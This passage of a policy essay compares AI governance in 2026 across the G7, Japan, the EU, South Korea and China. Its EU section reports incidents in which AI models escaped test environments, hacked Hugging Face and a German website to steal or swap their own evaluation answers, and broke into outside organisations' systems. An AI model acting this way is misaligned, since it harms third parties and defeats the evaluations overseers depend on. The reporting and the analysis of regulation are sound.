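The leaders met in Evian on 15–17 June. Much of the attention went to access to American models, although the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto had expected the summit to focus on improving AI safety (*G7 France*, 2026). Days before the summit, the US government had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models, and the other members realised how easily they could lose technology they relied on. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined the leaders for a working lunch, along with AI executives from every G7 country. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners"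 scheme that would let selected countries or companies use advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

The G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026) has one paragraph on frontier AI, in which the leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the opportunities and risks, and the G7's cyber experts to share more information. The paragraph does not mention the Hiroshima process.

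Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, judged the summit more generously. He thought its digital commitments were few but substantial, and reported that the leaders had also agreed on "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. That would be a real advance if governments acted on it. But the talk of trusted partners had little visible effect. Although Britain is as close a partner as the United States has, three months later the White House asked companies to withhold new models from it.

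### Would more summits have kept it going?

The Seoul thresholds for severe risk lapsed because the next host had other priorities and nobody else was responsible for them. The Hiroshima code could have lapsed for the same reason in 2025, when Canada hosted the G7 and had little interest in frontier safety. But by then the OECD had a questionnaire, a website and a deadline for submissions, so Canada's lack of interest did little damage. This suggests that handing the scheme to a standing body preserved it better than more summits would have.

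I'm less sure that the OECD deserves all the credit. Japan kept supporting the process. For example, it held a forum on trustworthy AI in January 2026 and co-hosted an event about the framework at the New Delhi summit. The G7 also has the same seven members every year, which gives it more continuity than the AI summits. The French figures suggest that political attention still brings in participants. A permanent staff can keep a scheme running between hosts, but France's year in the chair probably did more than routine administration to get ten French participants to report.

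The OECD also preserved fairly little. It cannot make Meta fill in the questionnaire or verify Microsoft's answers, and the G7 has not given it a mandate to do either. A summit could at least have tried to get governments to agree to outside checks. Given the record of AI summits since Seoul, I doubt it would have succeeded, and a failed attempt could have left Japan without even the voluntary reports.

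The United States takes the G7 chair in 2027. Because Trump rejects global schemes to control AI, he is unlikely to promote the Hiroshima code, and the OECD may have to recruit organizations to report without the host's help. The United States is also an OECD member and could obstruct the framework there. If the large American developers report again next year, that will be better evidence that the framework can last than the current total is.

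### An institute with 31 staff and a target of 200

Japan founded an AI safety institute, J-AISI, in February 2024, soon after the Bletchley summit. It is part of IPA, a government technology agency under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency, and works with 12 ministries and agencies and five research organisations. Its director, Akiko Murakami, is also a senior executive at the insurance group Sompo, according to J-AISI (2026).

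J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes the institute as a "virtual organization" whose many layers make it hard to respond quickly. Limits on public-sector pay also make specialists difficult to recruit. In April 2026 the institute had 31 staff, including people on loan from IPA and research institutes who kept their other jobs.

J-AISI's main products have been practical guides for companies on how to evaluate an AI system, attack it to find its weaknesses, and respond when it causes harm. In September 2025 it also released a free evaluation tool. The Cabinet Office wrote in its plan that J-AISI could not build evaluation tools or carry out evaluations itself. According to the plan, NEC and other contractors had made the free tool, and a national research institute had prepared Japanese-language test data that J-AISI then shared abroad under its own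 name. J-AISI also had not looked for hidden backdoors in models or for deliberate attempts to manipulate users. It had produced mainly guides because it lacked the people and money to do more.

The Cabinet Office was arguing for a bigger institute, so it had a reason to stress the current one's weaknesses. But few governments are this frank about a body they created, and the staff numbers support the account.

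Supplementary budget funding for J-AISI rose from ¥380 million in the 2024 financial year to ¥8.8 billion in 2025, or about £44 million at the exchange rate the Cabinet Office used. Part of the 2025 money will go to another institute for research on robot safety. The full sum is about two-thirds of AISI's £66 million a year, but supplementary budgets are one-off, and in December 2025 the ruling party was still asking for stable annual funding.

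That same month Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi asked ministers to build a staff of 200, on a par with Britain's. The Cabinet Office's roadmap sets targets of 60 people by the end of the 2026 financial year and 100 by the end of 2028, but gives no date for reaching 200. In early 2026 officials were asking other ministries to lend 13 people for a year or two each. Such loans fill posts quickly but will not by themselves produce specialists who can test a frontier model.

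Access to models is the other weak point. J-AISI signed a memorandum with Anthropic in October 2025 to share information about evaluations and develop tests together, but the published summary includes no commitment to provide access to unreleased models. By July 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos had raised fears of cyberattacks, the government wanted to work with foreign agencies and developers to get the latest models early, according to CoinGeek's *Japan bolsters AI defenses in wake of cyberattacks*, which relied on The Japan Times. In October, J-AISI also held its first technical workshop with South Korea's institute, a two-day meeting of 30 people from the two countries, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*.

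Takaichi also wants Japan to host an AI summit as early as possible, even though the Hiroshima process, Japan's best-known initiative, survived by leaving the summit circuit. These positions are consistent if Japan mainly wants a summit to publicize its institute and its companies.

### A law without penalties

Japan's parliament passed an AI law in May 2025, and it came fully into force that September. Only one of its 28 articles is really addressed to businesses, and the law contains no penalties, according to the law firm One Asia Lawyers in *日本の AI 法制* (2026).

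The law mostly imposes duties on the government. It set up a headquarters for AI strategy and requires the government to produce a national plan, prepare guidelines that follow international norms, collect information and investigate cases in which AI violates people's rights. The government can then advise or instruct the businesses involved, which have a duty to cooperate with its policies, as Murakami explained in a March 2026 presentation, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート2026年度以降の活動の方向性について*. The Cabinet Office expects J-AISI to help investigate deepfakes, copyright violations, discrimination in hiring and other problems.

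The Cabinet Office describes the guidelines as following the Hiroshima process. Japan has thus brought its own international initiative into domestic law, which gives the code support there that a change of G7 chair could not remove. The guidelines remain voluntary.

The law is light for sensible reasons. Officials can revise guidelines much faster than parliament can amend an act, and they worried that Japan was behind in developing and using AI. A company that wants to keep working with Japanese ministries may also take their advice seriously without the threat of a fine. The approach is weakest with foreign developers, who have less to lose by ignoring a Japanese ministry. The law creates a duty to cooperate but sets no penalty for a company that refuses to let J-AISI test its model.

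The law may become stricter. In the second national AI plan, which the Cabinet approved in July 2026, the government promises to review the rules actively and continuously, including the law itself, and CoinGeek reported that ministers were open to penalties for misuse. But the government has also become more ambitious about industry. It plans to declare that Japan aims to rank behind only the United States and China in AI, according to *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026), a Jiji Press report, and to invest heavily in self-driving vehicles and robots. Ministers who want companies to build these products in Japan will probably be slow to threaten those companies with fines.

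## Binding AI law in the European Union and South Korea

Japan's AI law sets no penalty for a company that refuses to cooperate, but the European Union and South Korea have passed laws with binding duties for AI developers, backed by fines. They are the best places to look for evidence of whether a statute makes a leading position harder to lose. Although the Union is not a country, its AI law covers 27 countries and is the strictest of any government that has tried to lead.

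### What the AI Act requires of the most capable models

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as hiring or medical devices. A separate part covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Since August 2025, every company offering such a model in the Union, wherever it is based, has had to keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

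The most capable models carry extra duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train it, according to The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. These operations are the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs, so the threshold measures the size of the training run, not what the model can do. The European Commission, the Union's executive, can also designate a model because of its capabilities or impact. The developer then has to:

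- tell the Commission when it knows it is developing such a model
- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model with adequate cybersecurity

The risks include loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). AISI studies much the same risks, but no British law requires developers to address them.

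Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Meta gains less by refusing to sign than it would by ignoring the Seoul commitments, because the Act's duties still apply to it and it can expect more questions from the regulator.

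### What the AI Office can do since August 2026

During the first year of these duties, the AI Office, part of the Commission, could only ask companies to cooperate. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to compel them. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three increasingly strong powers. The Office can demand documents. If those are not enough, or if its scientific advisers raise an alert, it can evaluate the model, with access that may include source code. It can then require the company to reduce a risk or, in the most extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

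The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3 per cent would exceed €9 billion.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* explicitly lists the power to restrict models from the European market, so Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the firm William Fry, seems to have been wrong when he told MLex (2026) that the Office lacks it. He made a better point that a restriction might achieve little if people could still get the model on the internet, which is a particular problem with open models.

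The Commission calls its private compliance discussions with developers its "first tool of choice", and plans to use the new powers where those discussions fail. A new regulation, in force since 10 August, sets out how companies must give access for an evaluation, how the Commission chooses outside experts and how a company can answer preliminary findings, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. These procedures are necessary because a company could otherwise challenge a fine on the ground that the Commission had improvised the process.

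### Few testers, and a long wait for Mythos

The Office has far more legal power than AISI but fewer specialists. A Commission official told Soares that the Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in its regulation and compliance team. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people. AISI had over 100 technical staff by then.

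The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the Union's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, a think tank, for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 independent scientists also advises the Office. The scientists add expertise the Office could not easily hire, but most have university jobs and cannot replace a permanent testing team.

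The Union also struggled to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model. In May, thirty members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission asking for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to have access. A parliamentary committee also invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined, citing the short notice. Anthropic agreed in principle to provide access in June, but ENISA did not start testing until September. In the meantime, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, pointed out that access would become mandatory in August where necessary, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

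It is unclear whether the approaching deadline helped. Anthropic agreed before the powers took effect and handed over the model afterward. The Next Web noted that the Commission had not said whether pressure produced the agreement, and that nobody had disclosed which version of the model ENISA was testing. Even with the AI Act, the Union got access later than Britain, which got it without a law.

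A law should matter more when a company does not want to cooperate. Anthropic could withhold Mythos 5.1 from AISI without breaking any British rule, whereas a company that refuses an evaluation by the EU's AI Office risks a fine. The White House could still order a developer to refuse, but it would have more reason not to than in Britain's case, because the developer would lose more by leaving the much larger European market.

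### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models in use. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Office also wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data or joined the informal talks.

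By then the Commission had more serious incidents to deal with. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to their own evaluation. Anthropic then admitted that Claude had got into the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. The testing company Irregular had mistakenly given the model a real internet connection, and Claude exploited weak passwords and poorly protected services, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026).

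Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that Europe had learned of the Hugging Face attack "from a corporate blog". In September, researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had taken over a German website and used it to swap test answers. This time, a spokesman confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report and was looking into it, according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026).

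In October the Office sought more information from OpenAI and Anthropic after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported this on the day Virkkunen announced in Dublin that enforcement had begun. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European organisations and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments. It had received the replies by 24 November.

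Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as December 2026, though the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found either company in breach.

Opening proceedings within five months would be fairly quick. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the Union's law on online platforms. The Commission opened its first case against X within months after that law's main duties took effect, but the early cases produced no fines in the first year. OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore face a long investigation before anyone knows whether the new powers will have serious consequences for them.

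### Does the Act cover a model that escapes a test?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear how the Act applies when a company means to test a model in isolation and the model gets out.

Scannell thinks the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to testing, and that calling an escaped agent a product in service would be "a bit of a stretch". An anonymous Commission official answered that the Office would not police testing itself, but could act once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as with Hugging Face, which has customers there. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

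The comparison is a reason to hold someone responsible, but it does not establish whether this law does so. The Commission also told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty".

The Commission seems to have a stronger case under Article 55 of the Act, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then not have to argue that an agent's hacking counted as a product launch.

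It would probably still have to show that these duties already applied to the models involved, which would be easier for a model already on sale. MLex described the OpenAI models as unreleased, but The Next Web reported that one was Sol, the company's flagship, so it is unclear whether any of them was on sale.

If the companies' reading of the exemption prevails, the Act will have a large gap, because a model can hack, deceive or copy itself in a laboratory months before its release. AISI's incident in July showed that a test can harm outsiders. Lagodinsky said the Act would need updating if the exemption were that broad.

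### What the Union delayed and what it dropped

Parliament and the member governments have already amended the Act once, mostly to delay it. The Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and the part on AI took effect on 27 July 2026.

| Measure | Earlier plan | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for the most capable models | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | In force and enforceable |
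| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child abuse material | Not in the original Act | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| AI Liability Directive | Proposed in 2022 | Withdrawn |

The delays affect many people, including job applicants unfairly rejected by AI systems, who will wait 16 months longer for the Act's main protections. But the omnibus did not change the rules for frontier models, and the new ban made the law stricter. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes both the ban and the new dates. Breaking the ban can cost a company up to 7 per cent of its turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated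 nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

The AI Liability Directive was easier to drop than the high-risk rules because it had not become law. It would have helped people harmed by AI win compensation, partly by easing the burden of proof. In February 2025, in the week of the Paris summit, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. It could do that alone, whereas postponing the high-risk rules required the agreement of the Parliament and the member governments and took eight months.

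### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of the law promotes the AI industry by supporting research, data centres and start-ups. It also regulates "high-impact" AI in fields such as energy and finance, requires labels on some AI-generated content, and sets safety duties for "high-performance" AI.

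South Korea's safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, ten times the European threshold. The operator may have to plan how to manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life, according to Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026). A draft notice from the science ministry described this as identifying, assessing and reducing risks, managing incidents and submitting the results. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* notes that the draft also used criteria other than computing power to decide which systems were covered.

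When the law took effect, the government believed that no model in Korea or abroad met the criteria for these rules, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Larger training runs should bring some models over the threshold, but it was a cautious place to start.

The newspaper's headline also gives Korea too much credit by contrasting the country's technical threshold with a European focus on particular uses. The European Union had its own computing threshold for general-purpose models, and the duties attached to it had already applied for five months.

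| | European Union | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety duties apply from | August 2025 | January 2026 |
| Computing threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations, with other criteria |
| Highest fine for breaking them | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 30 million won, about $20,000 |
| Fines available | Since August 2026 | Generally suspended until at least January 2027 |

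Korean officials can fine a company only if it ignores an order to correct the problem. The maximum fine would be 0.003 per cent of revenue for a company with worldwide revenue of 1 trillion won, which is one of the thresholds for requiring a foreign firm to appoint a representative in Korea. Cho (2026) reports in *Could you be fined for AI content?* that officials expect the representative rule to cover only a handful of companies, such as Google and OpenAI. These companies would hardly notice the fine, but they might care about a public order because they want access to the Korean market.

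During the grace period the ministry will generally not investigate companies either. It makes exceptions for serious harm, such as deaths or human rights violations, according to the US government's International Trade Administration. The ministry did reject calls to suspend the duties themselves (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). But officials have said they may extend the grace period, depending on international standards and market conditions.

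Six months after the law took effect, companies were still complaining that the criteria for high-impact AI were unclear, the Korean newspaper Edaily reported. The amendments that came into force that July instead directed public bodies to consider AI products first when buying, and provided help for people who have difficulty using AI.

### An institute with a place in the law

The Korean act provides a legal basis for a national AI safety institute, which neither AISI nor the American centre has. The institute's job is to protect people's lives, bodies and property from AI risks and to maintain trust in the technology. Article 12 allows the science minister to run an institute but does not require it, so the act does not guarantee that one will continue.

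The South Korean government opened the institute inside a state electronics research institute in November 2024, a month before the Assembly passed the act. The planned staff was about 30, roughly the size of Japan's institute in 2026 and less than a third of AISI's technical team. Although the statute provides for the institute, it has played a supporting rather than leading part in the network's joint tests, which is consistent with its small size.

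The Seoul summit probably contributed more to the creation of South Korea's AI safety institute than to the passage of its AI law. President Yoon Suk-yeol promised the institute at the summit in May 2024, and it opened six months later. Members of the National Assembly had already been working on AI bills for years. An earlier version of the law lapsed when the parliamentary term ended, about a week after the summit, so hosting the summit had not been enough to get it passed.

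The summit may still have influenced the content of Korea's law. The rule that a developer must manage risks throughout a model's life closely resembles what companies had promised in Seoul. Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister for AI policy, said in January 2026 that the ministry was working from "the most basic level of global consensus". However, the EU had already adopted similar duties, so the idea could have come from EU law. Korea also left the most ambitious Seoul plan out of its law. Ministers at the summit had wanted to define the point at which a model's risk becomes too severe, but Korea uses its computing threshold only to determine which developers have duties.

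### How much does a statute protect?

Korea offers the clearest evidence that a law can outlast its sponsors. The Assembly impeached Yoon 12 days before it passed the AI Basic Act, and he lost office in April 2025. His successor, Lee Jae-myung, came from the opposing party, but his government still brought the law into force on the planned date. Both sides had supported the act, so it never faced a government determined to repeal it. It did, however, survive a political crisis that could easily have ended a president's personal initiative.

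The EU's AI Act has also held up under pressure from abroad. After the European Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law in July 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The Commission began enforcing the AI Act days later. Within three months it was questioning two of the leading American developers, though a final decision to fine them would be a harder test.

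The main weakness of both laws is how much they leave to officials. Korea's ministry suspended most enforcement without changing the act, and the government sets the computing threshold by decree. The EU's law grants enforcement powers, but the budget determines how many people are available to use them. A government that has lost interest can avoid a public argument about repeal by keeping the law and investigating nobody. Britain could have the same problem if it passed its promised law without funding a regulator.

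The European Union's record so far is better than that. Its AI Office used its powers within weeks, questioning the companies with the most serious known incidents. South Korea has not yet had the chance to do the same. The first real sign of whether it would is whether the ministry lets the grace period end in January 2027.

### Has anyone copied these laws?

South Korea has come closest to following the EU's AI Act. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the Korean law as following the EU's example, and both laws cover risky uses, labels for generated content and very large models. Korea borrowed the AI Act's structure but set very small penalties.

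The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) groups the AI Act with the laws of Korea and Vietnam and with proposals in Canada and Brazil, because all of them treat AI as a product safety issue. This similarity does not prove that one legislature copied another, since legislators facing the same technology can reach similar answers, and product safety was a familiar model long before the AI Act. No country seems to have adopted the EU's full system for frontier models, with compulsory evaluations and fines based on worldwide turnover, and there is no clear case of a country copying Korea's law.

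The European Union has influenced companies more than governments. Most of the leading American developers signed its code of practice, and they must follow its rules if they want European customers. Some may find it easier to use the same safety procedures everywhere, which would spread the European rules to other countries without legislation there. This influence depends on enforcement, because companies have little reason to change their procedures if nobody checks whether they comply.

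Postponing the high-risk rules does not help the Union promote the AI Act as a model abroad. Korea's duties for high-impact AI are already in force, although without regular fines, while the European rules for similar uses will not apply until December 2027. Governments considering the Act as a model can see that the Union found part of it too difficult to apply on time.

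## China's institutions and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China is asking other governments to join an organisation it founded, while the European Union hopes they will copy its AI law. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China was slower than Britain to build institutions for AI safety, but its main message to other governments has changed little since the Bletchley summit.

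### Equal rights to develop AI

China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, to the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Wu offered more dialogue on AI safety and called for an international mechanism open to all countries. He also said that countries of every size have "equal rights to develop and use AI" (BusinessLive, 2023). Only 28 countries attended, so this was partly a point about who should write the rules.

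President Xi Jinping had proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative a few weeks earlier. UN Secretary-General António Guterres later called WAICO a "natural development" of that initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China has since signed the broad summit texts from Paris and New Delhi, but not the Seoul ministers' statement, which is the most specific of these texts on severe risks.

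### Who does the work of a safety institute?

China has no single counterpart to AISI. The closest in name is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which its founders presented around the time of the Paris summit in February 2025 as China's answer to foreign safety institutes. It is an umbrella group for existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry. So far it has mostly represented Chinese experts abroad. Like France's INESIA, it depends on what its members choose to do.

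The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance is a research institute, though it calls itself Beijing-AISI, which makes it sound like a branch of a national agency. In January, the People's Daily (2026) published a conversation about superintelligence with Zeng Yi, describing him as the institute's director and a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He can therefore get his views into the Communist Party's main newspaper, but that gives his institute no authority over AI companies.

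Chinese regulators do have such authority. Since August 2023, rules have required many companies to pass a security assessment before they offer generative AI to the public. These assessments have mainly covered content and data, not whether a model could help build a weapon or escape its operators' control. Still, a Chinese developer would find it much harder to refuse its government access to a model than an American developer would to refuse AISI. China's weakness is more likely to be the lack of a well-known body that publishes its findings on severe risks than a lack of access to models.

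Beijing-AISI's most visible recent work is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng led the report with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and Beijing-AISI supplied much of the writing group. Contributors included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, as well as state research bodies and foreign academics.

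The writers considered crime, false information and attacks on critical systems the most pressing dangers, because these already do a good deal of harm. They classed loss of control, deception and self-replication separately as catastrophic and existential risks, and thought people still understand too little about what could trigger them. For harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse, they wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set thresholds in advance and keep the ability to shut a system down.

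This is close to what companies promised in Seoul. MiniMax, one of the contributors, was among the Chinese companies that made that promise but had not published a framework by 2025. The report states that it does not represent the position of any country or institution, so it is better evidence of what Chinese experts think than of what the government will require.

### The agreement signed in Shanghai

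China first proposed WAICO at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Xi raised it that November at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea, according to Fudan University. No country formally announced that it would join until the signing ceremony on 16 July 2026.

The 29 signatories include China, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, 10 African countries and a large group from Asia, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* pointed out that no member of the G7 or the European Union had signed. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to CCTV (2026): Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November, Chinese officials were counting 38 founding members.

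The organization's membership overlaps with that of the groups Britain helped to form. Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya all signed at Bletchley, and Kenya also belongs to the network of safety institutes. These governments have not obviously switched camps, since joining both has little downside and a country with few AI specialists has good reason to take help from whoever offers it.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has analysed the text of the agreement. It gives WAICO four purposes:

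- develop AI that serves people and is available to all
- expand cooperation and create a fair, non-discriminatory environment for AI development
- narrow the gap between countries by making AI technology and services more accessible
- address the risks of AI together and promote safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI

Only the last of these is about safety. WAICO also has six functions, including matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, training people, aligning technical standards and supporting open-source development. None of the six, as Magliveras describes them, involves testing models or investigating incidents. The agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI.

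A Council of all members will make decisions, and a Secretariat will support it. The Council is supposed to work by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, provided at least two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, 18 votes would be enough at the smallest permitted meeting, or fewer if some members abstained. Magliveras mentions no veto for China, so the other members could in theory outvote it. But as founder and host, China should have a good deal of influence over a young organisation with few other sources of support.

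The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras worries that WAICO could start with three members and make decisions on a single vote. That could happen only if one of the two members present abstained, because one vote out of two is less than the required two-thirds. But he is right that an organisation with so few full members would not really be global.

### Staff, money and ratifications

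China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November (Beijing Daily, 2026), and the foreign ministry said three days later that China was the first country to ratify it. Russia's government followed that month, and in its decree it instructed the Russian foreign ministry to notify Beijing (Vesti, 2026).

It is unclear whether a third country has ratified the agreement. The Russian business site Klerk.ru (2026) reported that it would take effect on 26 November, but gave the same date for the Russian decree, so the site may have confused the two.

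| | Under the agreement | Known by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Open to all states | 38 founding signatories |
| Entry into force | After three ratifications | China and Russia have approved it; no confirmed third country |
| Council | Meets every year | One report of a first meeting, in Beijing |
| Secretariat | Based in Shanghai | No known staff number |
| Money | Annual contributions, donations and income from projects | No known budget |

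Members will pay according to classes borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN's postal agency, with some allowance for what each can afford. WAICO can also take money from companies and individuals if the Council agrees and the gift does not distort WAICO's purposes. That condition may become important because the companies with the most reason to donate are probably those that want to sell AI to the members.

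On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's planning agency, said the country was still working to bring the organisation into operation, according to CRI's *China fördert konkreten Betrieb von Weltorganisation für KI-Zusammenarbeit* (2026). Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said much the same on 9 November. WAICO therefore had a treaty and a headquarters city before it had a working staff. Britain, by contrast, hired staff for AISI without a statute and still has not passed one.

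The only account of a members' meeting comes from Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Iran's delegates asked for a department on AI ethics and for affordable access to computing power and models. They also urged members to deal with military AI, which the agreement excludes. The newspaper contradicts itself on when Iran signed, so its account should be read with some caution. But it suggests that members will bring their own grievances to WAICO, and that China may have trouble keeping them to the subjects the agreement covers.

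### A promised law

China also made two statements about AI risk in November 2026 that had little to do with WAICO. In one, on 3 November, its planning agency said it would speed up work on a basic, comprehensive AI law. China has binding rules for particular AI services but no single national AI law (Caixin, 2026).

The agency wants safety standards and ethical guidance to cover an AI system from its development to its use. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn* reported that officials would review the rules regularly and amend those that no longer fit. Companies would get transition periods, and some industries would get "sandboxes", where firms can experiment under relaxed rules. Wang also stressed that developers and operators must disclose risks, incidents and security flaws.

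Some coverage treated the plan as a response to the danger of losing control of AI, a reading that the South Korean broadcaster SBS (2026) attributed to Bloomberg. That reading is plausible because, according to Sina Finance (2026), Wang referred to the year's AI safety incidents and called for countries to share warnings and information about flaws. But the reported measures would suit ordinary cybersecurity just as well. The agency also gave no date for a bill, and Britain's experience shows that a government can keep promising an AI law for a long time.

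China could pass an AI law more easily than Britain in one respect, because the Party controls the legislature and a bill would not have to survive an election or a hostile committee. That control would also let the leadership soften or suspend the law just as easily. Ministers are unlikely to write rules that hold back Chinese developers much, since the planning agency wants to keep encouraging open AI development until at least 2030.

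### A warning in the Party's journal

The stronger statement on severe risks appeared on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, Qing Yuan (2026) warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. During an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself, systems could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and could even threaten human survival.

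The passage on human survival is as blunt as anything in the AI summit declarations. A Party journal also carries more authority than a report by academics, though an essay there is not a policy decision. The passage is one sentence in a long text. Qing Yuan gave more space to faked recordings of politicians, AI attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, and treated the gap between rich and poor countries as a separate major problem. According to World Bank figures cited in the essay, a few developed countries had 87 per cent of large models and 91 per cent of AI venture capital.

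The proposed remedies, which *Qiushi*'s website published again on 27 November (2026), are milder than the warning. Under these proposals, governments should set red lines and always keep AI under human control, but each should be free to choose rules that suit its own conditions. Since a general agreement is unlikely soon, they should start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust through projects that produce visible results.

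There is a sensible case for starting with easy subjects, since governments that distrust each other may learn to work together on flood warnings before they discuss their most powerful models. But cooperation on floods does not teach anyone how to contain an AI agent, and the essay gives no date or condition for moving on to the harder subjects. If the danger is as close as Qing Yuan suggests, building trust slowly may not be enough.

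### Leadership on safety or on access?

The argument that China is filling a gap left by others rests mostly on American behaviour. In June 2026 the United States cut foreign users off from Anthropic's best models, and in September Trump told the United Nations that he rejected global control of AI. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS, a Slovak think tank, thinks such sudden changes could make China look like the more predictable partner. She was one of three experts who gave their views in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026).

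Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, expects China to gain influence even if WAICO never replaces the existing forums, because an organisation that trains officials and helps set technical standards can gradually change what governments regard as normal. He fears that members will come to accept state control of information along with the technology. But he described China's bid for leadership as more aspirational than effective so far.

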